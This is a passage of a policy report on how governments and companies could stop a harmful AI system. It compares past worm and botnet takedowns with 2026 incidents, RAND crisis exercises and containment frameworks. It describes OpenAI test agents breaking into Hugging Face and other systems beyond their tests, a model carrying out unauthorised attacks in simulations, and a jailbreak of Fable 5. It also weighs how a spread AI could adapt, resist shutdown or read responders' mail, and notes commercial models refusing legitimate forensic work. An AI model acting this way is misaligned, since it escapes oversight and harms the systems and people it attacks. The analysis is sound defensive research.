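| Morris worm | Sites' own connections | Each site | Infection of sites that unplugged in time | Days of disruption and delayed fixes |
| McColo | Two carriers | The carriers | Orders to six botnets | Infected machines, with spam fully back in four months |
| Conficker | Domain names | Registries, mostly as volunteers | Most of the author's orders | Millions of infected machines |
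| DNSChanger | Resolvers | An American court | The gang's control of lookups | At least 200,000 infected machines nine months later |
| WannaCry | One domain name | One researcher | Most of that version's spread | Encrypted files and unpatched machines |
| Sality | Domain names and direct links | Authorities in four countries | The operator's orders | Machines that still needed cleaning |

Control over a chokepoint worked when the software depended on a domain name or server that defenders could take over. It usually stopped the software from receiving orders, and sometimes from spreading, but did not remove it from infected machines. This was often good enough against a botnet, because most infected machines do little harm without orders. McColo's disconnection cut spam by well over half, even though no one had cleaned the infected computers.

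Partial removal does little to delay a program that is still spreading. On 20 November 2008, as Conficker was beginning to spread, a research network detected break-in attempts from about 3,000 infected computers an hour. By 9 am the next day, 15 hours after the number began to rise, it had reached 115,000 an hour, doubling roughly every three hours.

At that rate, if defenders had cleaned three-quarters of the infected machines, Conficker would have made up the loss in two doublings, or about six hours. Cleaning 99% would have gained them about 20 hours. These figures are rough, because older malware accounted for much of the initial count and a worm slows as it runs out of vulnerable machines. If defenders first slow the doubling to once a day, for example by patching machines or filtering traffic, cleaning 99% gains them almost a week.

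### How far an AI system resembles a worm

If an AI system spread across hijacked computers, defenders would again depend on owners who do not know their machines are infected or do not care. Conficker's victims could get a free patch, but Vixie wrote in 2012 that the number of infected machines had never dropped below six million. A government would probably have to isolate or clean many machines without their owners' help, and would need legal authority in each country.

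Whether an AI running on hijacked computers could be stopped in the same way depends on where its model runs. Each computer might run only a small program that sends questions to a model on a developer's servers. Those servers would then play the same role as McColo's, and the developer could stop every copy of the program by refusing its requests, at least until the program found another model to use. But if each computer has its own copy of the model's weights, there is no outside controller to cut off.

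The size of a large AI model would help defenders contain it. The Morris worm first entered a machine as 99 lines of code, and Conficker used so little computing power that many owners never noticed it. A model with a trillion weights needs two servers full of expensive chips, so it could run in far fewer places, and the owners of those servers would be more likely to notice it. This advantage shrinks if a much smaller model can do the same harm.

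Adaptation is the most serious difference between these outbreaks and an AI incident. Conficker's author released five versions in under five months and responded to the defenders within days of their announcement. But a person had to write each new version and get it to the infected machines, often through the domain names that the defenders were blocking. Machines that missed the update kept following the old rules, so the defenders could predict every domain name they would try. WannaCry also followed a fixed rule, shutting itself down whenever it reached one particular domain name, no matter how many infections this prevented.

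A capable AI system could change its plan on each machine without waiting for an update. If it lost one meeting point, it might set up another that no one could predict from its code. Perez warns that such a system could route around or resist an interruption. Copies that improvised separately might lose contact with one another or make mistakes that exposed them, but defenders could not count on finding one rule that worked against them all.

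Responders to an AI incident would also have to keep their communications secure. By late March 2009 the Conficker group's main mailing list had at least 300 members, and some of them feared that the worm's author was reading it. An AI agent that had broken into one member's email could read the group's plans and adapt before anyone carried them out.

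## The AI incidents of 2026

In June 2026 the American government got two of the world's most capable AI models taken offline everywhere within five hours of sending a letter, though neither model was acting on its own at the time. By comparison, opponents of the Conficker worm spent a year containing it. Two later incidents involved no government order to an AI company. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which stopped them itself, and in October many organisations took their own websites offline because of flaws in a programming language.

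### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that used it for defensive cybersecurity.

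On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of what happened next differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic. Digital Today, citing Politico, reported that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took about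 75 minutes to come to the phone. These accounts may describe different calls. Anthropic withdrew the models only after it received a formal order.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. LBC reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

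The letter cited national security powers but did not explain the concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, a way to make a model do something its safeguards should block. Other reported reasons included fears of unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the case for it. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and had turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new model releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded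 in technical facts".

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access to the models returned in stages. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

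Users in allied countries had lost access on the same terms as users in hostile countries, whom Anthropic said it was already blocking. The first approvals then went only to American organisations. Foreign customers could still use Anthropic's older models, so probably few were left without any AI, but they had learned that the US government could cut off access to the newest model in an evening. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the loss "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters.

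### How the order did on the four tests

The order reached every copy of the two models, because they all ran on machines that Anthropic or its cloud suppliers controlled. It is much less clear whether the order reduced the danger. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order removed an ability that anyone could get elsewhere.

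Users lost access less than five hours after the letter, whereas Italy could not get Cloudflare to comply with its order in seventeen months. The whole process took about a day from Amazon's first call, and most of that time went on deciding and arguing.

An order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans, including people who were using Mythos to defend their systems. A developer can obey a narrow order only if it can already tell its users apart. The collateral harm was still small compared with closing a cloud region or a national network, because nobody lost email, a website or an internet connection.

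The order was easy to reverse technically, but access came back only after more than two weeks of negotiation. Perez describes a more orderly procedure in aviation. In March 2019 the American regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Anthropic's models also returned on evidence of a fix, but the company and the government had to work out what would count as a fix after the models were offline.

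A bigger limitation of the case is that the government was trying to prevent misuse, and no AI system was resisting. The order shows that the United States can quickly get an American company to withdraw a model it hosts, even if the company disagrees. In the same period, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, although Perez says the request rested only on voluntary agreements. A foreign developer might have refused both the order and the request.

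### How Hugging Face and OpenAI responded

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July its monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out real threats among routine security alerts, flagged an intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company removed the attacker's access, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the passwords and access keys the attacker had reached. The company also began replacing other passwords and keys as a precaution, advised users to replace theirs, and informed the police.

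The company did all this without knowing who was responsible. It could tell that AI agents were behind the attack, but not which model they used. The last attacker action it recovered was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about two and a half days after the agents entered its systems, according to its later account, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Open-weight models are the hardest for a government to withdraw, and in this case one helped the victim. An emergency order that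 switched off hosted models would therefore do less damage to defenders who had prepared a model to run on their own machines.

OpenAI took longer to realise that the agents were its own. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked it, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A monitoring alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate unusual behaviour in one of its tests. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up and had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

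That was a week after the last recovered action. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents in a test but decided that the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face's clean-up protected only its own systems, and on 19 July agents in OpenAI's tests were still breaking into OpenAI's internal systems.

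OpenAI began the shutdown on 20 July. It stopped the tests and cut off the test machines' outside connections, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 29 July they found and stopped one more version. OpenAI owned the models and had full authority over the work, but still took nine days to find everything that was running. A government order would probably not have made the search much quicker.

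OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts, each on a different outside service. They used one to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. They also used public websites, such as code-sharing sites, without breaking into them. OpenAI named Modal, a cloud platform, because the agents had used an application belonging to one of its customers. Modal said its own platform had remained secure.

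### Would a chokepoint have helped before anyone knew the source?

Between 13 and 20 July, no one could have told a government which AI company to send an order to. Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using either a model on a company's servers or an open-weight model, which could be running anywhere. The intrusion was over by then, but officials might have faced the same problem if they had learned of it while it was still going on.

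Blocking domain names or addresses would have been a poor choice. The agents worked from short-lived machines and sent instructions through ordinary public websites, so a block would have cut off many legitimate users while the agents moved elsewhere. Cloud companies could have done better by suspending the accounts that relayed the attack, although the agents had others to fall back on. Hugging Face could have requested those suspensions itself.

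An order like the one in June would have stopped customers from using a public model, but it would not have affected the internal research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, which had no customers. To stop that model, a government would have had to tell every large developer to pause its internal tests. This would have worked, with far less harm to the public than closing a network. However, officials had no reason to suspect a test rather than a criminal gang, and the pause would have achieved nothing if a gang had been responsible.

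Surveillance at network hubs might have helped trace the traffic, although relays and encryption would have made this slow. The companies found the source by comparing stolen credentials. A public agency that could collect stolen credentials from victims and check them against developers' records might have found the match sooner, without controlling any chokepoint. The agency would also have needed developers to recognise trouble in their own systems, which OpenAI did only on 19 July.

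Hugging Face had informed the police by 16 July, but the two companies made the match themselves. State attorneys general became involved later, and Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena in August.

The agents' speed would have been a problem even if their source had been known. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions spanning roughly 108 hours, or about 160 an hour. At that average rate, the agents would have taken about 750 more actions between the government's June letter and users losing access to Fable. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing, so governments may well face the same problem again.

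### Websites that disconnected themselves

On 21 October the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, according to CNA's *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Security agencies in Britain, the EU, the United States and elsewhere advised organisations that couldn't install the fixes at once to consider going offline.

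Many organisations took systems offline or limited access to them. According to *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (Alion, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation shut down several systems until it could safely repair them, which left some people unable to read parts of Wikipedia that day. Edinburgh's city council, the Finnish government and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre also took sites down. The BBC limited access to its site, and Japanese banks and airlines took services offline.

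Some of these decisions were orders, but only from an owner to its own staff. *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the British government ordered dozens of its official websites offline, and that a minister told the House of Lords this was to protect data. The government did not need any power over the internet to do this.

Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to use the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by then. Ryan Austin, who helped find the flaws, said successful attacks did not seem widespread, although Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo said his team had built a working attack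 in less than a day.

Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber agency, said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than his agency had expected when it planned for the release, so the disconnections may not be what limited the attacks. Nobody has compared sites that disconnected with similar sites that stayed up. The disconnections also came too late to stop anyone who already knew about the flaws. Heaton (2026), in *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today*, reports that Amazon found an attempt from 17 October, four days before the announcement, and advised owners to look for signs of intrusion from that date.

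The owners acted quickly and precisely. Each organisation knew which machines were its own, could judge what it would lose by closing them, and could reopen them after installing the fix. An organisation could close its public website while its engineers stayed online to download the new version, whereas sites that disconnected to escape the Morris worm in 1988 had trouble getting the repair. Governments contributed a warning, and at least the German agency had prepared for it. The same approach could protect hospitals or banks from a dispersed AI system, since their owners can disconnect them without knowing where the attacker is, but it would not stop the system from attacking everyone who stayed online.

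### A wider set of incidents

In all three cases, the people who wanted to stop the danger knew which machines to act on, or could find out within days, and their owners were willing to act. None was a dispersed incident. The cases therefore suggest that a single company can be made to withdraw a model, and that victims can protect themselves before anyone has found the attacker. They give no evidence about whether a state could shut down copies on unlisted machines abroad, or what would happen if an AI system resisted being shut down.

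Perez has the broadest evidence on how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different laboratories each independently classified about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, using rules fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nothing was stopped in roughly 80%.

Where a stop would have been possible but did not happen, Perez found that the main thing missing for informational, economic and societal harms was legal or institutional authority, while for physical harms and AI agents it was the technical means. New legal powers alone would not supply those means.

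The Hugging Face incident fits this division awkwardly. OpenAI had the authority and most of the means to stop its agents, but it did not know that they were attacking another company. Perez's wider theory allows for this, because it also covers what evidence should trigger a stop and whose knowledge counts. But classifying incidents only by whether authority or technology was missing could hide cases where people mainly lacked information.

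The 80% figure also needs careful interpretation. An AI system may cause harm in a single answer, which leaves nothing to interrupt. If a company stops a malfunction within the first minute, the public may never hear of it, so a collection of known incidents probably understates how often companies succeed in stopping them.

Using two models to classify the incidents guards against the quirks of either one, but they may have learned from much of the same text and make the same mistakes. If each gets a yes-or-no question wrong for 10% of the 1,213 incidents, both will be wrong on about 12 if their errors are independent, but on about 121 if they make exactly the same errors, in which case they will always agree. Fixing the rules beforehand prevents a researcher from adjusting them to get a preferred result, but it doesn't prevent shared errors. These would matter most when classifying what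 was missing, because that depends on what someone could have done, which accounts of an incident often leave out.

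## What desk studies and crisis exercises found

Nobody has yet had to stop an AI system running on unlisted machines in several countries, so the evidence comes from desk studies and from exercises in which officials act out a crisis. RAND has produced much of both. Its researchers doubt that anyone could usefully shut down the internet. Participants in its exercises mostly wanted things a shutdown order would not provide, such as proof of who was attacking.

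### Shutting down the internet to stop one program

In a November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer considered what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI system that had spread around the world, or soon would, and was about to cause a catastrophe. One option was to shut down the internet through its routing, its naming system or its physical links. Vermeer listed what would have to be true for each approach to work.

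A shutdown through routing would require the American government to take control of nearly all the world's tier 1 carriers at once. The carriers would then have to quickly stop routing traffic, and the AI system would have to be unable to set up fast routes of its own through smaller networks. Vermeer thinks this last condition may be unrealistic for a highly capable system. Taking control would also be hard because most of the carriers are probably foreign. Monitoring systems elsewhere would detect the change and might automatically start reversing it.

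A shutdown through the domain name system (DNS) would require control of the root server operators. It would fail if resolvers could keep working from their stored copies or if the AI system did not need domain names. Vermeer calls this the more tractable option because all twelve operators are in the United States or allied countries. Their location would make the order easier to carry out, but not more likely to work. Vermeer concedes that a clever system could use numerical addresses, since "DNS is a solution to a human problem".

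Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. Thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to unplug cables, and nearly every government would have to agree. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic. This estimate may be too optimistic because it relies partly on the doubtful figure for northern Virginia's share of traffic.

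Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and would have to organise this without the internet. The volunteers who contained the Conficker worm relied on a mailing list to coordinate.

Vermeer is pessimistic partly because the paper assumes an AI system that can survive without human maintainers and threaten the American government's existence. Losing the DNS would hardly hinder such a system, but it might well stop a cruder program that relied on a few fixed domain names. The paper's conclusions therefore may not apply to less extreme incidents, the only kind that has happened so far.

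The paper excludes local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI system. Vermeer thinks both are probably essential to any overall strategy. The paper also excludes measures that would need long talks between governments, but shutdowns through routing or physical links need foreign cooperation anyway. Vermeer recommends that governments plan coordinated local and national responses in advance.

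Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that existing international organisations could do some of this planning. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and could then act without waiting for states to agree on a response. No comparable body has authority over cloud firms and carriers.

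Vermeer's alternatives to an internet shutdown are no more attractive. A nuclear explosion in space creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground, but only across about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would weaken the pulse, electricity grids might fail, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. Vermeer thinks AI programs built to hunt down the rogue AI, or to compete with it for computing power, would be more likely to work, but they are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

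Vermeer suggests releasing the hunting programs before shutting down the internet, while Gruetzemacher would contain the AI system first and then use the programs to remove surviving copies. The order matters because a hunting program needs a network to reach infected machines. If the network were already down, people would have to install the program by hand or reopen the network while the AI system was still running.

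### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe Robot Insurgency, a two-hour RAND exercise they ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of whom had held top posts. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

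The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

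Players disagreed about how to respond mainly because they disagreed about who was attacking. Those who thought it was China saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait, while those who thought it was a rogue AI wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

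The exercise provided an explanation for the attack after a week. OpenAI and Hugging Face took about as long to find one in July 2026, but they had matching credentials to help them. An attack by AI copies that no company recognised might remain unexplained for much longer.

The players identified steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening defences around critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These are mostly the local measures that Vermeer left out, and a government could start on them before it knew whether to confront China.

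Players also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug before the attack reached it. They had none, so they started with the sectors that the Department of Homeland Security defines as critical. But a sector such as energy or health care is too broad for an emergency order. Officials would need to know which machines were at risk, who could turn them off safely, and what else would stop working. In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could shut down robots, vehicles and industrial controls on a wide scale. They said it would need help from the companies that make and operate them, some of which are foreign.

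In one run, players pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks officials would use to coordinate. One run is weak evidence on its own, but the NHS had a similar problem during the WannaCry outbreak. An order to disconnect networks would also make it hard for officials to coordinate, even if the agents had not touched those networks.

In every run, players said that a global response to the agents would need China's cooperation, and they wanted a private channel to Beijing set up beforehand. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities are extending their national emergency framework to advanced AI. The framework covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, although concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning were still being developed. Through early contact, each side could at least learn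 whom to call and what evidence the other would accept.

### European officials and an open-weight model

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

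In this scenario, criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and harming a national asset. The government also has no independent way to assess the model and must rely on what the developer chooses to disclose. Something similar happened in June 2026, when Anthropic and the American government disagreed about how dangerous a reported jailbreak was.

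Halfway through the exercise, an open-weight competitor appears with the same abilities as FlowGPT and few safeguards. Because anyone can run the new model, the government loses the influence it had over FlowGPT's developer, and restricting FlowGPT would do little to stop the criminals.

The officials had not agreed on when a series of attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They needed international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow. They thought specific, practical advice to the people most at risk would be more useful than a general warning.

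### How far to trust these judgements

Both sets of exercises are useful for finding gaps in preparation. If experienced officials ask for a list that does not exist, somebody should probably write one. But the exercises cannot show whether a measure would stop an AI system, because nobody tested any measures against one. In Robot Insurgency, the second stage was written in advance, so the AI agents spread regardless of what the players decided in the first. All the players had American roles, so nobody had to decide how China would answer a request for help.

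The exercises also don't show how likely such a crisis is, because the organisers chose the scenario. Many of the American players already worked on AI or national security, which may have affected what they noticed. Decisions made in a two-hour discussion may also differ from those made after a week with little sleep.

Surveys of experts can cover more measures and get more careful answers, but they have a similar weakness. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 American experts because the effectiveness of various legal and policy measures remained uncertain. They used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and reconsider after seeing the group's views. This can show where experts agree, but they may agree because they have read the same few papers.

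The literature on AI emergencies is small. Vermeer helped write the Robot Insurgency report, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and later built on it. So agreement among these works should count for less than agreement between separate teams.

### Matching the response to the danger

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes according to how much infrastructure they disrupt:

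- **Class 0** measures affect at most a single facility. The developer might isolate a system or shut it down without outside help.
- **Class 1** measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by closing cloud regions or separating networks.
- **Class 2** measures shut down power or production across a wide area. They would probably disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

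An incident at a single provider should ordinarily need only Class 0 measures. Gruetzemacher expects the measures needed to jump suddenly beyond that point, because a system that has escaped one data centre has probably spread to many. The Hugging Face incident suggests there may be more cases in between, because several companies were involved and they ended it without closing a cloud region or a network.

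Gruetzemacher proposes that governments use a class of measures only if the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause. But the cost of a measure should be compared with the damage it would prevent. A week-long national shutdown would cost about $250 million, based on the Iranian communications minister's figure of $36 million a day. If the shutdown prevented only a tenth of the damage, the incident would have to threaten about $2.5 billion in damage before the shutdown was worthwhile. These figures include only monetary losses.

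The framework also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. Several AI systems might set off an unintended and harmful chain reaction, much as automated traders can cause a sudden market crash. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that would disconnect systems automatically and allow a quick restart. If an AI system is resisting efforts to stop it, Gruetzemacher recommends that officials escalate step by step and keep each restriction in place until they have verified that it is safe to lift.

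Using the wrong approach could make the incident worse, because a quick restart would release an AI system that was waiting for one. But people may not know at first which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher leaves how to tell the kinds apart to future work. The proposed circuit breakers also disconnect systems by default if the breaker itself is compromised. This is sensible if an AI system is trying to keep itself running, but a human attacker could compromise a breaker to cause an outage.

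It may be impossible to confirm that a resisting system is gone, since copies could lie dormant until the restrictions ended. Gruetzemacher thinks the surest remedy would be to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but doubts that any society would do either except after a near-existential disaster.

Researchers have been calling for better preparation since at least 2024, when *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues) examined the American government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats. The paper drew on fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also have to prepare without knowing what form a threat will take. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response,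 and a year later the European officials still had none to apply. The paper recommended mandatory incident reporting, regular drills at AI companies and government tracking of computing resources.

"Loss of control" can describe events of very different sizes. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides them into deviations that fall short of a national emergency, severe events that people can still contain, and human extinction. It also recommends giving AI systems only the permissions they need for a task. An agent that cannot reach the internet from a power station's network will not need to be disconnected from it in an emergency.

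### Finding the machines and cutting off their resources

To shut down a system, responders must first find the hardware it is running on. Barnett and colleagues think this is relatively easy if all the copies are in data centres. One method they suggest is tracing the system through its IP addresses, although the address responders see may belong to a relay. If copies have spread to personal computers or a botnet, finding them could be practically impossible, and the researchers are unsure whether any shutdown would be technically feasible. The last resorts they propose studying include turning off parts of the electricity grid.

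They want governments to begin tracking AI chips internationally before an emergency, because tracking will become harder with time. A register of large data centres would give officials a starting point, but it would not list a gaming computer running a small model or show that an intruder was using a registered machine.

A dispersed system would need computing power to keep operating. If it rented machines, it would also need money and accounts that passed the providers' checks. If it stole computing power, it would have to replace machines as their owners noticed and cleaned them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) observes that today's agents generally depend on a human for computing power and tools. An agent that could earn money and spend it on computing would no longer depend on any one person.

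Defenders could also intervene where a system tries to meet these needs. Barnett and colleagues suggest stricter identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work platforms. Such checks would be much less disruptive than closing a network, and companies could introduce them now. They would make it harder for a system to rent machines, but would not stop it from using stolen ones.

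Models have become better at copying themselves since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that models could copy themselves across deliberately vulnerable test machines that had no defences, but nobody has shown that copies could survive for months while defenders tried to remove them.

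Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, judged in November that current models need so much storage and computing power that their covert spread would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. Hintze also notes that a model that copies its weights makes an exact copy, so the copies do not evolve as living things do. A weakness that defenders find in one copy may therefore exist in all of them, even if each copy follows a different plan.

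Whether a model would try to spread without instructions is a separate question. In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models were improving at several of the skills needed for self-replication, but only in controlled, simplified tests. No model in those tests had behaved harmfully on its own, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But on 28 September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This makes it harder to assume that a model will use its abilities only when someone asks, although the attacks were not self-replication.

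### Five measures compared

The share of an AI system that a measure can reach depends on where the system is running. Speed, precision and reversibility depend more on the measure itself, so the table has one verdict for each of these and three for reach.

| Test | Model withdrawal | Cloud account closure | Domain seizure | National disconnection | Root shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, single-provider incident | High: every copy is on known machines | High in a rented account, none on the developer's own machines | Low: the system can run without a name | Low: the data centre keeps running | Low: the system can run without names |
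| Reach, multi-firm incident | High once someone identifies the developer | Medium: the agent may have other accounts | Low: the agent can use addresses or public websites | Medium: blocks attacks across the border but not within it | Low: stored addresses still work |
| Reach, dispersed incident | Low: copies have their own weights | Low: misses hijacked machines | Low, unless all copies need one known name | Low: copies keep running on both sides of the border | Low: copies can store addresses |
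| Speed | Fast: hours if the developer cooperates | Fast: minutes or hours once the provider knows the account | Medium: stored answers take time to expire | Fast with a few gateways, slow with many carriers | Slow: stored records last up to two days |
| Precision | Fair: users lose a model but keep their networks | Good, unless the account belongs to a hijacked business | Good: mainly affects the name's owner | Very poor: cuts off a whole population | Worst: disrupts lookups worldwide |
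| Reversibility | Good technically, though approval may take weeks | Good if the provider keeps the data | Good, with a short delay | Mixed: links return in hours, but some harm is permanent | Mixed: lookups recover, but trust in the root may not |

Among these five measures, more collateral damage does not bring a stronger effect. National disconnection and root shutdown would harm by far the most people, yet neither has high reach in any type of incident. They interrupt connections but leave the machines running, whereas withdrawing the model or closing an account can stop the machines.

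All five measures have low reach in a dispersed incident. Withdrawing the model would do much more if the copies still relied on a developer's servers. Closing accounts would do more if the copies could run only in commercial data centres, but cloud companies would have to act together and know which accounts to close.

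## Does using the lever split the internet?

Countries that have faced or feared a cut-off from internet chokepoints have so far changed suppliers much more often than they have left the internet's shared system of names and addresses. Russia, China and several European governments have tried to depend less on American firms, but their networks still use the same address system, and normally the same root zone, as everyone else's.

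This matters in an AI emergency because cloud firms and AI developers, which many governments want to replace, are also best placed to stop an AI system.

### Three kinds of fragmentation

*Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016) distinguishes technical, governmental and commercial fragmentation. Technical fragmentation is a fault or change in the infrastructure that keeps systems from exchanging data or from working the same way everywhere. A rival root zone that sent people to a different website under the same name would be a clear case. Governmental fragmentation comes from policies that limit what people can do online, such as blocking a website or requiring companies to store data inside the country. Commercial fragmentation comes from business practices with a similar effect, such as refusing customers in a particular country.

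Their 28 examples range from alternative roots to company firewalls and hotel Wi-Fi, so we learn little about how serious a case is from the word "fragmentation" alone. They suggest asking whether the fragmentation already exists, whether anyone intended it, how deep it goes and whether it does harm. A company firewall is deliberate, but it is shallow and usually beneficial.

*Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) points out that sanctions on media can involve all three kinds. When the European Union banned Russian state broadcasters in 2022, governments gave the order, internet providers changed how their DNS resolvers answered, and platforms removed the broadcasters' channels.

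In *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, calls most of what others describe as fragmentation "alignment". He means that states are trying to make networks follow national borders while keeping the shared protocols. He expects every attempt at a technical break to fail, because a country that adopted an incompatible protocol would lose contact with everyone who kept the old one.

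Mueller (2020), in *Hague keynote sovereignty in cyberspace*, said that only incompatible versions of the basic Internet Protocol would split the internet. Under this very strict definition, two countries that used the same protocol but cut every connection between them would not have split it. Mueller calls such a country a "digital island" and doubts that any major economy would choose to become one.

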